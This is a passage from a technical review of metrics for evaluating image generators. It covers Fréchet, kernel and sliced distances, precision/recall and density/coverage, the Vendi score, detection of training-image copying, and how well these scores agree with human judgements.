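| Inception | Fréchet | 87.2% |
| Inception | MMD | 89.4% |

With CLIP and with DINOv2, the two distances detected the same share in each of the six datasets. However, the test was rather easy, and with detection rates near 100%, the choice of distance could make little difference.

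Gallegati and colleagues report one advantage of the sliced distance: its scores are more consistent across datasets. The same damage should raise a score by a similar amount in every dataset, and they measured the discrepancy as the average absolute log2 ratio between two datasets' scores. Replacing MMD with the sliced distance lowered this average from 1.07 to 0.87 with CLIP, and from 1.16 to 0.95 with DINOv2.

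The comparison is probably unfair, though, because the MMD scores are squared distances and APEX's appear not to be, and taking the square root of a score halves this figure. APEX's DINOv2 vectors have length √3 and 3,072 features, so their variance along a random direction averages at most 3/3,072, or about 0.001. The reported distance between two random samples of COCO photographs is 0.00138, which is too large for a squared distance between samples of the same data. Squaring APEX's scores would double its figures to 1.74 and 1.89, which are worse than those for MMD.

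### A sliced distance without a network

MSW, from Haouchat and colleagues, uses no trained network. It slides 24 filters, each a 5 by 5 pattern of stripes or checks, over three colour channels (brightness, red against green, and blue against yellow), and repeats this on smaller and smaller copies of the image. Each filter gives one number at every position. MSW pools these numbers over all positions and images in a set, sorts them, and compares the two sets' sorted lists. A 256 by 256 pixel image gives over 60,000 numbers per filter at full size, whereas a feature network gives a single vector per image.

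The researchers measured the weakest change that each score detected in at least 80% of trials with 500 images per set. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and blur is measured in pixels.

| Change | FID | CMMD | MSW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on faces | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| Blur on faces | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Red-green checkerboard on photographs | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Smooth shading on photographs | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

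MSW was the most sensitive score for nine of the ten changes tested, all except shading. Checkerboard patterns are a realistic flaw because the layers that enlarge an image inside a generator often produce them. The feature networks miss these patterns partly because evaluators resize the images first. On 256-pixel photographs, resizing removed more than half of the pattern's strength.

Another test either removed fine detail from photographs or added it, changing every image by the same pixel distance. MSW rose by about the same amount in both cases. FID and CMMD rose when detail was removed but not when it was added, so they may miss a generator that oversharpens its images.

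High sensitivity is not always useful. Noise of 0.0005 is an eighth of one grey level, too small to see, but a generator with that flaw could score worse than one that draws dogs with five legs. MSW is also weaker at detecting differences in content. It needed a median of 32 images per set to tell photographs of two kinds of object apart, against 8 for FID and CMMD, and it never separated cars from trucks. Its filters do not respond to a constant colour tint of any strength, which CMMD and FID both detect. However, on the last six steps of Stable Diffusion, MSW ordered the sets correctly in about nine of ten trials with the smallest sets, and in every trial with 64 or more images per set.

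Haouchat and colleagues also ran the Inception and CLIP features through MSW's own statistical test in place of the Fréchet and kernel distances. The detection thresholds for CLIP did not change for any of the ten perturbations. Those for Inception moved by one step on the scale of strengths for seven perturbations and improved in five of those cases. MSW still had the lowest threshold for nine of the ten. Detection therefore depended mainly on the features measured in each image.

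### Where the distance does matter

The choice of distance matters when image sets are small. Chen altered the Inception features of real CIFAR-10 images in four ways and counted how often each score detected the change with 200 images per set. The features were reduced to 128 dimensions. A score that could not detect the changes would still flag one about 5% of the time.

| Change to the features | FID | KID | MIND |
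|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5% | 8% | 6% | 18% |
| Random noise added | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Average shifted | 67% | 97% | 93% |
| Two of ten classes missing | 93% | 88% | 83% |

KID and MIND were much better than FID at detecting a shift in the average, and FID was slightly better at detecting missing classes. None of the three was good at detecting a small change in spread. This is a serious gap because a loss of variety often appears as reduced spread in the features. FID gets better at this with more images. In a similar test with 1,000 images, it detected a 5% reduction in spread three times out of four.

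The scores can therefore rank models differently when the models differ in variety. Chen tested this with truncation, a setting that makes a GAN's pictures more typical and less varied, somewhat as guidance does for diffusion models. For BigGAN, with 450 images per comparison, KID worsened steadily as truncation got stronger, while FID improved at first and then worsened. For StyleGAN2 faces, with 5,000 images for FID and 2,500 for the kernel scores, FID, KID and MMD with a Gaussian kernel all worsened at every step. The small image sets could explain the disagreement on BigGAN, although the two tests also used different generators and reference sets.

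Differences in the shape of the feature distribution are harder to detect. Chen altered the features while keeping their mean and covariance fixed, then checked whether each score rated a strong alteration worse than a mild one. FID and KID did so in 45 to 61% of trials, close to the 50% expected from guessing. KID's cubic kernel responds to skewness in theory, but with 200 images KID ordered the skewed sets correctly only 61% of the time.

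For most comparisons, the choice of network therefore deserves more thought than the choice of distance. The Fréchet distance is usually adequate with 50,000 images and clearly different models. With a few thousand images, KID or a sliced distance on the same features is safer, and either is fast enough to compute repeatedly during training.

### Checking a kernel or sliced score

These scores have more settings than FID, and the settings vary between programs. A report should give the kernel and bandwidth, or the number of directions for a sliced distance, along with whether the features had length 1, whether the score is squared, and which estimate the program used. For example, Jayasumana and colleagues' paper gives the unbiased estimate of MMD, but Haouchat and colleagues note that the released CMMD code uses the biased one.

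The bias hardly matters for CMMD if the features have length 1. The kernel is then always at least 0.980, so the bias is at most 0.04 with 1,000 images in each set and about 0.001 with 30,000. CMMD also cannot exceed 40 in this case, so a higher value means the program did not rescale the features to length 1.

Scoring two random samples of real images against each other is a quick test of any implementation. An unbiased KID or CMMD should be close to 0 and sometimes slightly negative, while a biased CMMD should be only slightly above 0. In Gallegati and colleagues' tests, two random samples of COCO photographs had an average CMMD of 1.62, more than twice the 0.721 that Jayasumana and colleagues measured between Muse's images and COCO. Their program probably used the biased estimate without rescaling the features, so its CMMD values are not comparable with those in the original paper.

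## Separating image quality, variety and copying

A generator can score badly because its pictures look wrong or because it makes too few kinds of picture, and a single distance does not show which. Suppose images have just one feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for real images. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 makes only typical images, while one with the same mean and standard deviation 1.5 makes many images unlike any real one. The Fréchet distance is 0.25 for both. A kernel distance has the same problem, and *CADMA* (2026) criticizes CMMD for it.

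*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) reports the same problem in StyleGAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN2. One version made good faces with limited variety, while another made varied faces that were nearly all visibly broken. Their FIDs were almost equal because FID gave more weight to variety than to quality on these faces. BigGAN's images of lemons and broccoli had good FIDs even though they missed much of the variety in real photographs. Photographs of lemons differ little from one another, so missing some of that variety adds little to FID.

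### Precision and recall

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed pairing recall with precision, the share of generated images that fall among the real ones. The original method grouped the features into clusters and produced a curve of values. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the clusters with nearest neighbours:

1. Encode 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. They used VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier.
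2. For each real image, measure the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour, and draw a ball of that radius around the image. They chose k = 3.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one ball.
4. Repeat with balls around the generated images. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one of these.

With a single feature, the balls are intervals on a line. Let the real points be 0, 1 and 5, the generated points 0.5, 8.5 and 12, and k = 1.

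| Real point | Distance to nearest real neighbour | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 to 9 |

The point 0.5 lies in two balls, 8.5 lies only in the ball around 5, and 12 lies in none, so precision is 2/3. But 8.5 is not close to any real point, and it counts as realistic only because 5 is an outlier and outliers have large balls.

Recall has the same weakness, and in this example bad output raises it. The generated point at 0.5 is 8 away from its nearest generated neighbour, so its ball runs from −7.5 to 8.5 and contains all three real points. Recall is therefore 1, even though no generated point lies within 3 of the real point at 5.

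Naeem and colleagues found this effect in StyleGAN images. They set aside the most isolated images, which tended to be distorted, and gradually added them back. Recall rose by more than 11% on celebrity faces and 15% on bedrooms. When they compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67, although both should be close to 1.

### Density and coverage

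Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements that use only the balls around real images. Density is the average number of these balls that each generated image falls in, divided by k. Coverage is the share of the balls that contain at least one generated image.

On the same points, 0.5 lies in two balls, 8.5 in one and 12 in none, so density is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. Every real ball contains a generated point, so coverage is also 1. Both scores are perfect even though two of the three generated points are bad, so they are more misleading here than precision was. Density reaches 1 because counting 0.5 twice offsets the zero for 12.

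The new scores work better with larger k. With k = 5, an image that lies only in an outlier's ball adds a fifth of a point to density, whereas precision would count it in full. Naeem and colleagues also calculated the expected scores of a perfect generator. An image from such a generator is equally likely to take any place in the order of distances from a given real image, so it falls inside that real image's ball with probability k/N, where N is the number of real images. On average it falls inside k of the N balls, which makes the expected density exactly 1. When the real and generated sets are the same size, the expected coverage is close to 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for k = 5.

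However, density has no upper limit, and a poor generator can score high. Stein and colleagues computed these scores with DINOv2 features, 10,000 images and k = 5. On CIFAR-10, the early generator ResFlow had a density of 1.91, against 1.01 for real test images, and its precision was almost the same as theirs (0.87 against 0.88). Yet people misjudged only 9% of the images in its test, and its recall was 0.01. Precision and density therefore need a variety score alongside them, and even then they can badly overrate a generator whose images cluster in the middle of feature space.

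Stein and colleagues also scored DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model, on ImageNet at guidance scales of 1.5 and 4.

| Images | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 21.0 |
| DiT-XL-2, guidance 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 79.4 |
| DiT-XL-2, guidance 4 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 99.2 |

The distance shows only that stronger guidance made the match worse, while precision and recall show that the images became more typical and less varied. Coverage barely moved, because a few generated images in the middle of a class can lie inside the balls around many real images.

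All four values depend on the feature network, k and the number of images, so scores from different papers often cannot be compared. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), which introduces a one-step generator, reports precision and recall alongside FID and computes the values that earlier papers left out.

### Sanity checks that the metrics fail

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that every current metric of this kind is flawed. The paper tests six pairs of metrics on artificial distributions where the correct behaviour is known. For example, when the generated data lacks some kinds of real data, precision and density should stay high, while recall and coverage should fall. The table gives the results of ten checks for the two pairs described above.

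| What differs between real and generated data | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The average, with one outlier added | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| The spread | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Nine of ten clusters vanish one by one | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Nine of ten clusters shrink together | pass | fail | fail | pass |
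| Clusters vanish or new ones appear | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| One wide cluster replaces two | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| A ring surrounds a sphere without touching it | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Hollow spheres of different sizes | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| One feature among many identical ones | fail | fail | fail | fail |

There were four more checks of this type. All four metrics passed the one with a heavy-tailed feature and failed the one that compared continuous values with rounded ones. The other two used overlapping cubes, and no metric came close to the correct answer of 0.2.

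Of the newer alternatives, probabilistic precision and recall did best, passing 9 and 7 of the 14 checks respectively. They replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. The symmetric versions handled the hollow spheres, but symmetric precision wrongly changed whenever clusters went missing. α-precision, β-recall, precision cover and recall cover each passed 4 to 6 checks. All twelve metrics failed the checks with cubes, rounded values and one differing feature.

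Another 13 checks tested whether the values come close to 0 or 1 when they should. Precision passed 2 of them, recall 4, density 8 and coverage 7. Density reached about 200 in some high-dimensional tests, although identical distributions score about 1. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

The checks use shapes such as cubes and hollow spheres rather than photographs, but Räisä and colleagues argue that a metric that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is reasonable for the outlier and missing-cluster checks, which correspond to known faults of generators, but less so for the check with rounded values, which they designed for tabular data. They also accept that an imperfect metric can be useful. The coverage figures for DiT-XL-2 fit their results, since coverage also failed the check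 on spread.

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) proposes two repaired scores. Clipped Density limits each generated image's contribution to 1 and shrinks any ball larger than the median to the median radius. In the three-point example the median radius is 1, so the ball around 5 runs from 4 to 6 and no longer contains 8.5. The contributions are 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 1/3. The method then scores the real points against each other in the same way, which gives 2/3 because 5 is isolated. Dividing 1/3 by 2/3 gives a final score of 0.5, which means that the generated set is as good as one in which half the images are real and half are bad.

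Salvy and colleagues checked this reading by replacing more and more CIFAR-10 images with bad ones. Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage fell linearly, unlike the older metrics. The scale is therefore clear for mixtures of good and useless images, but a typical generator makes images that are all slightly wrong, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

### Measuring variety without real images

Recall and coverage need a reference set, and a text-to-image user who wants twenty different zebras may not have one. Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts a measure from ecology that estimates the effective number of species in a population:

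1. Compute the similarity of every pair of images, such as the cosine between their feature vectors, so that an image has similarity 1 with itself. This gives an n by n matrix K.
2. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. They are never negative and they add up to 1.
3. Compute VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

Three identical images have a Vendi score of 1, and three completely different ones have a score of 3. If two are identical and the third is completely different, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. With a feature network, the calculation can use a matrix with one row per feature instead of one per image, so it takes about as much computation as FID.

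Friedman and Dieng advise reporting a quality score alongside the Vendi score, because a set of unrelated bad images would also score well. Calculating the Vendi score within each class is also important. Stein and colleagues found that strong guidance made DiT-XL-2's images within a class much more alike. With DINOv2 features, the average score per class, from 100 images each, fell from 14.17 to 5.61, compared with 15.93 for real photographs. But with Inception features, the score for all classes together rose from 89 to 130, because guidance makes the classes more distinct. CLIP and SwAV features also ranked the guided and unguided models in the wrong order, while DINOv2 features ranked them correctly.

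Some networks are unsuitable for this score. With MAE features, real photographs scored 1.10 per class, as if each class contained about one picture. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds an order setting that controls how much common items count. It recommends a low order for measuring variety and an infinite order for finding duplicates. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or 1.5 in the example with two identical images.

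The average DreamSim distance between pairs of generated images is simpler. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out that it equals the total variance of the features after rescaling each vector to length 1. Let z and z′ be the rescaled vectors of two independent images, and let m be their mean. Then

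E[1 − z·z′] = 1 − E[z]·E[z′] = 1 − ‖m‖², because z and z′ are independent, and

Tr Cov(z) = E‖z‖² − ‖m‖² = 1 − ‖m‖², because every z has length 1.

An evaluator with 10,000 images can average the vectors once instead of comparing 50 million pairs. The result exactly matches the average over distinct pairs if the covariance uses N − 1 as its divisor.

Total variance is a crude measure of variety, though. If a set consists of g equal-sized groups of identical images, and the groups are completely dissimilar, the average distance is 1 − 1/g. Going from 10 groups to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles. The average distance is most useful for comparing a few images from the same prompt. Passaro and colleagues used it this way on text-to-image models trained to score well on a reward model, which tend to lose variety. Their method produced up to 29% more variety than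 the usual method at the same reward.

### Why copying scores well

A generator that returns random training images gets a near-perfect distance from its training set, because only the small-sample error remains. Copying also does well on the scores in this section. Every copy sits at the centre of a real ball, so precision is 1 if the reference set contains the copied images. Each of the N balls contains its own centre and k other real images, so a copied image lies in k + 1 balls on average. The density is then (k + 1)/k, or 1.2 for k = 5, which is better than the 1.0 expected of a perfect generator. The Vendi score stays close to that of the training set.

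*A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) confirmed this on medical scans, where copying could expose a patient's data. FID and MMD both improved as the share of duplicated images rose.

### What Stein and colleagues found

Stein and colleagues searched for copies among 100,000 images from each of 41 generators. They used pixels, because a copy in the strict sense matches its source pixel by pixel. For each generated image, they found the nearest training image and calculated

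(distance from the generated image to that training image) / (average distance from that training image to its k nearest training neighbours).

Dividing by the second distance is necessary because a plain blue sky is close to many other pictures in pixel distance, so a small distance alone doesn't indicate copying. If a generated image is 2 away from its match and the match is typically 10 away from its own neighbours, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests a copy. The researchers had to choose k and the threshold by hand for each dataset, and they advise against using the percentages to compare models.

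Most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10 copied some training images exactly, and the more powerful ones copied more. CIFAR-10 is small and contains many duplicates, which encourages copying. The search found no conclusive pixel-level copies on ImageNet, FFHQ or the bedroom photographs. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL-2's ImageNet images closely reproduced the content of a training image without matching its pixels, and some of these may just be typical pictures of classes that vary little. Copying therefore does not explain why the best ImageNet models had good FD-DINOv2 scores. The search could not rule out images that combine pieces of several training pictures.

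### Why automatic detectors failed

Checking matches by hand is slow, so Stein and colleagues tested three automatic detectors. AuthPct is the percentage of generated images that count as authentic. An image counts as inauthentic if it is closer to its nearest training image than that training image is to any other training image. The C_T score compares how far generated images and held-out test images are from the training set, and a strongly negative value should mean copying. FLS-POG fits a small Gaussian around each generated image and counts the Gaussians that match the training set better than the test set.

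The researchers replaced the training set with test images, which the generators could not have copied. AuthPct and C_T hardly changed, so they must have been measuring something else. A two-dimensional simulation shows what this was:

| Simulated generator | AuthPct | C_T | Modified C_T | FLS-POG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, copies nothing | 41% | −0.2 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Returns only the centre of each cluster | 20% | −16.1 | −0.9 | 60% |
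| Copies the training set | 0% | −25.3 | −16.7 | 90% |

AuthPct classified most of the perfect generator's output as inauthentic. C_T scored the collapsed generator almost the same as the copier, because points at the centre of a cluster are close to every training point. On ImageNet, real validation photographs had an AuthPct of 70%, lower than ten of the eleven generators, so AuthPct mostly reflects how realistic the images are.

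FLS-POG did well in the simulation, but on real generators it did not track the number of copies found. The modified C_T, which treats the training and test sets alike, measures whether generated images are closer to the training set than to the test set. It worked better, but still did not correlate well with the amount of copying on CIFAR-10.

### Tests with an error rate

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, argue that the problem is the comparison used to decide what counts as suspicious. A generator that has copied nothing cannot prefer its own training images to other images drawn at random from the same source. This gives a test:

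1. Take equal numbers of training images and held-out images from the same source.
2. Count the generated images that nearly duplicate a training image, and subtract the number that nearly duplicate a held-out one. A near-duplicate lies within a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.
3. Shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" 199 times and repeat the count each time.
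4. If few shuffles give a count as high as the original, the generator has probably copied.

They tested it on 29 small generators trained on parts of CIFAR-10, using 500 images from each. Four generators copied heavily, 24 copied almost nothing and one was borderline. The count detected all four copiers and wrongly flagged none of the 24. The older data-copying test, on which C_T is based, also detected the four but flagged 10 of the 24. Simply counting how often the nearest real image was a training image flagged 7 of the 24, even with the same shuffling, because an overfitted model's images tend to be closer to its training images without being copies of them.

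Copying fell sharply as the training set grew. With 100 training images, 483 of the 500 outputs were copies. With 500 training images, 103 were copies, and with 1,000, there were 2 copies in one run and 6 in another. The model trained on all 50,000 images produced none, although a sample of 500 would usually contain no copies even if the model copied one time in a thousand.

Majhi and Bagchi also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 61 training images that it was already known to reproduce. They used SSCD, a network built to detect copies, to measure the similarity between each image and the pictures generated from its prompts. They then compared this with the similarity for ordinary captions whose images the model had not memorised. The test confirmed copying for 36 of the 61 images, at an expected false discovery rate of 5%. The comparison was essential because a picture generated from an image's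 caption resembles that image more than it resembles a random image, even when nothing has been copied. Without the comparison, the test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorised.

This is progress, but both tests require access to the training images, and the one for single images also requires a list of candidate images to check. The evidence comes from small generators and one family of text-to-image models.

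A copying check can also miss copies if it covers too few images. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) chose its embryo image generators by both FID and copying, because copying can lower FID. It used SSCD to compare 50 images from each model and guidance setting with the training set, and concluded that the models had not memorised it. If 1% of a generator's images were copies, a sample of 50 would contain none about 60% of the time. A sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

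## Comparing the scores with human judgement

Researchers check whether a better score means better pictures by asking people to judge the same generators. People and scores usually agree when the generators differ greatly in quality. They often disagree when the generators are all fairly good, partly because of what researchers ask people to do.

### Four ways to ask

In a real-or-fake test, a person looks at one image at a time and decides whether it is a real photograph or generated. The share of wrong answers is the human error rate, which is 50% if people can only guess. The test measures realism, so a dull but convincing snapshot does better than a beautiful picture with an obvious flaw.

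In a pairwise test, a person sees two images, usually made from the same prompt, and picks the better one. Small differences are easier to spot side by side, but the result depends on the instructions, because someone asked to pick the "better" image may judge its realism, its attractiveness or its fit to the prompt. Arena websites collect many such choices and turn them into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual scale, a generator rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons.

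In a grid test, people choose between two grids of pictures, so one unusually good or bad picture matters less. In a rating test, people score each image on a scale, often from 1 to 5. Gallegati and colleagues had people rate damaged images against the originals and collected 900 ratings, about six for each of 150 combinations of dataset, type of damage and severity.

Real-or-fake tests are the easiest to extend to new generators. Testing eleven generators against real photographs takes 11 tests, and a twelfth generator adds one. Comparing every pair of the eleven takes 55 tests, and a twelfth adds 11.

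None of these designs measures variety well, and even a grid reveals only severe repetition. If a generator could draw only 50 different pictures of a zebra, all equally often, a random grid of nine would have no repeats about 47% of the time.

### The generators of 2023

Stein and colleagues ran what was then the largest study of how well people can tell generated images from real ones. They tested all 41 generators from their comparison of metrics, with at least 25 participants for each. Every participant judged 40 practice images and then 200 test images, half of them real, with no time limit, and saw the correct answer after each response. In total, 1,036 people gave over 207,000 test answers.

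Stein's participants were given practice and feedback to make them as accurate as possible, which probably lowered their error rates. They misjudged at most 30% of the images in any test with faces, whereas *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, a 2025 study of how people recognise generated pictures, cites earlier evidence that people can find GAN portraits indistinguishable from real ones. Error rates from studies with different designs are therefore hard to compare.

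The table shows the average published error rate for each type of generator. Transformer generators build a picture from a grid of codes. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) decode random numbers into a picture, flows transform noise through reversible steps, and consistency models are related to diffusion models but use only a few steps.

| Type of generator | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
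|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 42% | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| GAN | 30% | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| Transformer | – | 20% | 21% | 17% |
| Consistency | – | – | 16% | – |
| VAE | 13% | – | – | 9% |
| Flow | 9% | – | – | – |

Diffusion models were significantly ahead of every other type of model on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. On faces they were level with GANs and transformers, but the study included only one diffusion model for faces.

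These generators date from 2023 or earlier. Researchers trained each one only on the dataset they tested it on, and the largest images were 256 pixels wide. We can't learn much about current generators from the error rates, but the rates are still useful for testing the scores.

The error rate also depends on the real photographs mixed in with the generated images, and people doubt these photographs more when the generated images are convincing. The ImageNet photographs always came from the same pool of 2,000, but people wrongly called 15% of them fake in the test of StyleGAN-XL and 33% in the test of a strongly guided DiT-XL-2.

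Outside CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between the human error rate and any common score computed from Inception features, including FID. FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models that people found more realistic. On ImageNet, for example, GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, but people misjudged only 21% of the images in its test, compared with 25% to 33% for the diffusion models.

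The researchers generally sampled each generator with the settings that gave its lowest FID, which probably understates how realistic the diffusion models can look. Raising DiT-XL-2's guidance from 1.5 to 4 increased people's error rate in telling its images from real ones from 29% to 33%.

### Which feature networks agree with people

Stein and colleagues then kept the same images and the same Fréchet formula but changed the feature network. Distances computed with large CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE networks agreed with human judgements much better than FID did. DreamSim also did well, except on ImageNet, the most varied of the four datasets. SwAV, SimCLRv2 and the classifier ConvNeXt did poorly.

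For DINOv2, the published tables list the distance and the human error rate, so anyone can calculate their correlation for each dataset. A good distance should fall as the error rate rises, which gives a correlation close to −1.

| Dataset | Number of generators | Correlation of FD-DINOv2 with human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.98 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.92 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.77 |
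| Faces | 9 | −0.45 |

With only nine face generators, a correlation of −0.45 could easily be due to chance. StyleNAT and StyleGAN-XL had similar FD-DINOv2 scores (229 and 240), but their human error rates were 30% and 16%. InsGen had a much worse distance (436) and the second-highest error rate (26%). The claim by Stein and colleagues that DINOv2 "solves the discrepancy with human evaluators" is therefore too strong for faces, but it is reasonable for bedrooms and, with some exceptions, for ImageNet. For example, the diffusion model ADM and StyleGAN-XL had nearly the same FD-DINOv2 on ImageNet (203 and 215), but people misjudged 27% of the images in ADM's test and 15% in StyleGAN-XL's.

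*GICDM* (2026) later found the same weaknesses when it compared fidelity scores such as precision and density with Stein's human error rates. With Inception or VGG-16 features, almost none of the scores correlated significantly with the error rates. There was also no significant correlation for the face generators. The paper proposes a correction for hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be near neighbours of very many others. With DINOv2 and DINOv3 features, the correction kept or improved the agreement with human error rates for two scores, Clipped Density and symmetric precision, but often made it worse for the others.

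As with ResFlow on CIFAR-10, high precision did not mean realism. Of the nine face generators, the VAE had the highest precision with DINOv2 features (0.86), but people made the fewest errors telling its images from real ones (9%). The choice of distance again mattered less than the choice of network, since the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the generators in nearly the same order on any one network's features. A fast approximation of the sliced Wasserstein distance matched human judgement poorly across several networks.

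### Damaged images

The scores match human ratings of visible damage fairly well. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026), which introduces an image generator, tested two Fréchet-type distances on PIPAL, a collection of distorted photographs with human ratings based on about 1.13 million judgements. The distortions include blur, noise and the artefacts of GANs and upscaling software. For each of 116 distortions, the researchers calculated the distance between the set of damaged images and the set of clean ones, then compared it with the average human rating.

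The correlations were 0.70 for 5cFID, a variant of FID, and 0.71 for the other distance, hFWD (after reversing the sign, so that higher means better). Both are far too strong to be due to chance. But a correlation of 0.7 explains only about half the variation in human ratings, so the distances often rank similarly severe distortions in the wrong order. The test also compares damaged photographs with clean ones, which is easier than comparing two good generators. Jayasumana and colleagues found that subtler damage could even improve FID.

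The range of quality probably matters in the same way when people judge generators. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset where FID agreed with people, the human error rate ranged from 9% to 44%, the widest range of the four datasets.

### A text-to-image model that stopped early

Jayasumana and colleagues looked for a case in which FID would contradict people's judgement of an obvious difference. They used Muse, which first refines a small picture and then a larger version of it. The full model ran 24 rounds of refinement on the small picture and 8 on the larger one. They deliberately made the pictures worse in the other version by stopping after 20 and 3 rounds.

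Both versions generated an image for each of 1,633 prompts from PartiPrompts, which range from simple objects to complicated scenes. They used the same random seeds, so the two images for a prompt had similar content and raters could concentrate on quality. Three raters judged each pair, and a version won if at least two of them chose it.

| | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts won with raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
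| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID extrapolated to unlimited images | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

The raters agreed almost perfectly, but FID and KID scores were both better for the pictures the raters judged worse. Small-sample bias does not explain this, because the extrapolated FID was also better for those pictures. Only CMMD ranked the pictures in the same order as the raters.

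This is good evidence that FID can be wrong about a difference nearly everyone notices, but weak evidence for CMMD, because a random score would have a 50% chance of ordering one pair correctly. The raters also judged images generated from PartiPrompts, whereas the scores were computed on images generated from COCO captions.

### Adding the prompt to the distance

FID does not depend on which image was generated from which prompt. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that does, and gives the example of a model that draws a cat when asked for a dog and a dog when asked for a cat.

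Their score, cFreD, is the average over prompts of the Fréchet distance between the real and the generated images for that prompt. A dataset usually has only one real image per prompt, too few to calculate a separate covariance. The formula therefore assumes that image and prompt features together follow a Gaussian distribution, so that an image's expected features are a linear function of its prompt's features. Let y stand for the features of a real image, ŷ for those of a generated one and x for those of the prompt. Then

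cFreD = ‖μ_y − μ_ŷ‖² + Tr[ (Σ_yx − Σ_ŷx) Σ_xx⁻¹ (Σ_xy − Σ_xŷ) ] + Tr[ S + Ŝ − 2 (S^½ Ŝ S^½)^½ ].

Σ_yx is the covariance between image features and prompt features. S = Σ_yy − Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xy is the covariance of the real images that remains after removing what the prompt predicts, and Ŝ is the same for the generated images. The first term compares the overall averages, the second compares how the images change with the prompt, and the third compares the remaining spread.

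The cat and dog example can be worked out with a single feature. Let x be 1 for the prompt "dog" and −1 for "cat", and let the image feature be 1 for a picture of a dog and −1 for a cat. Real images have y = x, and the faulty model has ŷ = −x. If the prompts are equally common, both sets of images have mean 0 and variance 1, so the ordinary Fréchet distance is 0. But Σ_yx is 1 and Σ_ŷx is −1, so the second term of cFreD is (1 − (−1))² = 4. The prompt determines each image feature exactly, so the third term is 0 and cFreD is 4.

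Koo and colleagues computed cFreD using image features from the giant version of DINOv2 and prompt features from a CLIP text network, then compared it with human choices on three benchmarks. HPD v2 contains pictures from nine models and one real photograph for each prompt. PartiPrompts has votes on four models. For the third benchmark, they generated images for 1,000 COCO captions with nine more recent models and took the models' human Elo ratings from a public arena. The table shows the share of model pairs that each score put in the same order as people did. The PartiPrompts figures are calculated from the published rankings.

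| Score | HPD v2 | PartiPrompts | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 87% | 100% | 42% |
| FD-DINOv2 | 87% | 100% | 36% |
| CMMD | 80% | 100% | 31% |
| CLIP score | 16% | 50% | 47% |
| cFreD | 91% | 100% | 67% |
| ImageReward | 84% | 100% | 81% |
| HPS v2 | 89% | 100% | 81% |

On COCO, cFreD was the only one of the four distances that ordered more than half of the pairs correctly. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the best FID of the nine models, although people ranked it seventh. SDXL, its successor, had a slightly worse FID (10.31 against 10.14) but an Elo rating 138 points higher. The preference models did better than cFreD, as one would expect from networks trained on human choices.

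The paper's main figures are squared correlations, which don't show the direction of the relationship. On COCO, the figure is 0.29 for FD-DINOv2 and 0.33 for cFreD, but FD-DINOv2 was on average worse for the models that people preferred, so its 0.29 reflects disagreement with human preferences. Even cFreD's 0.33 is modest.

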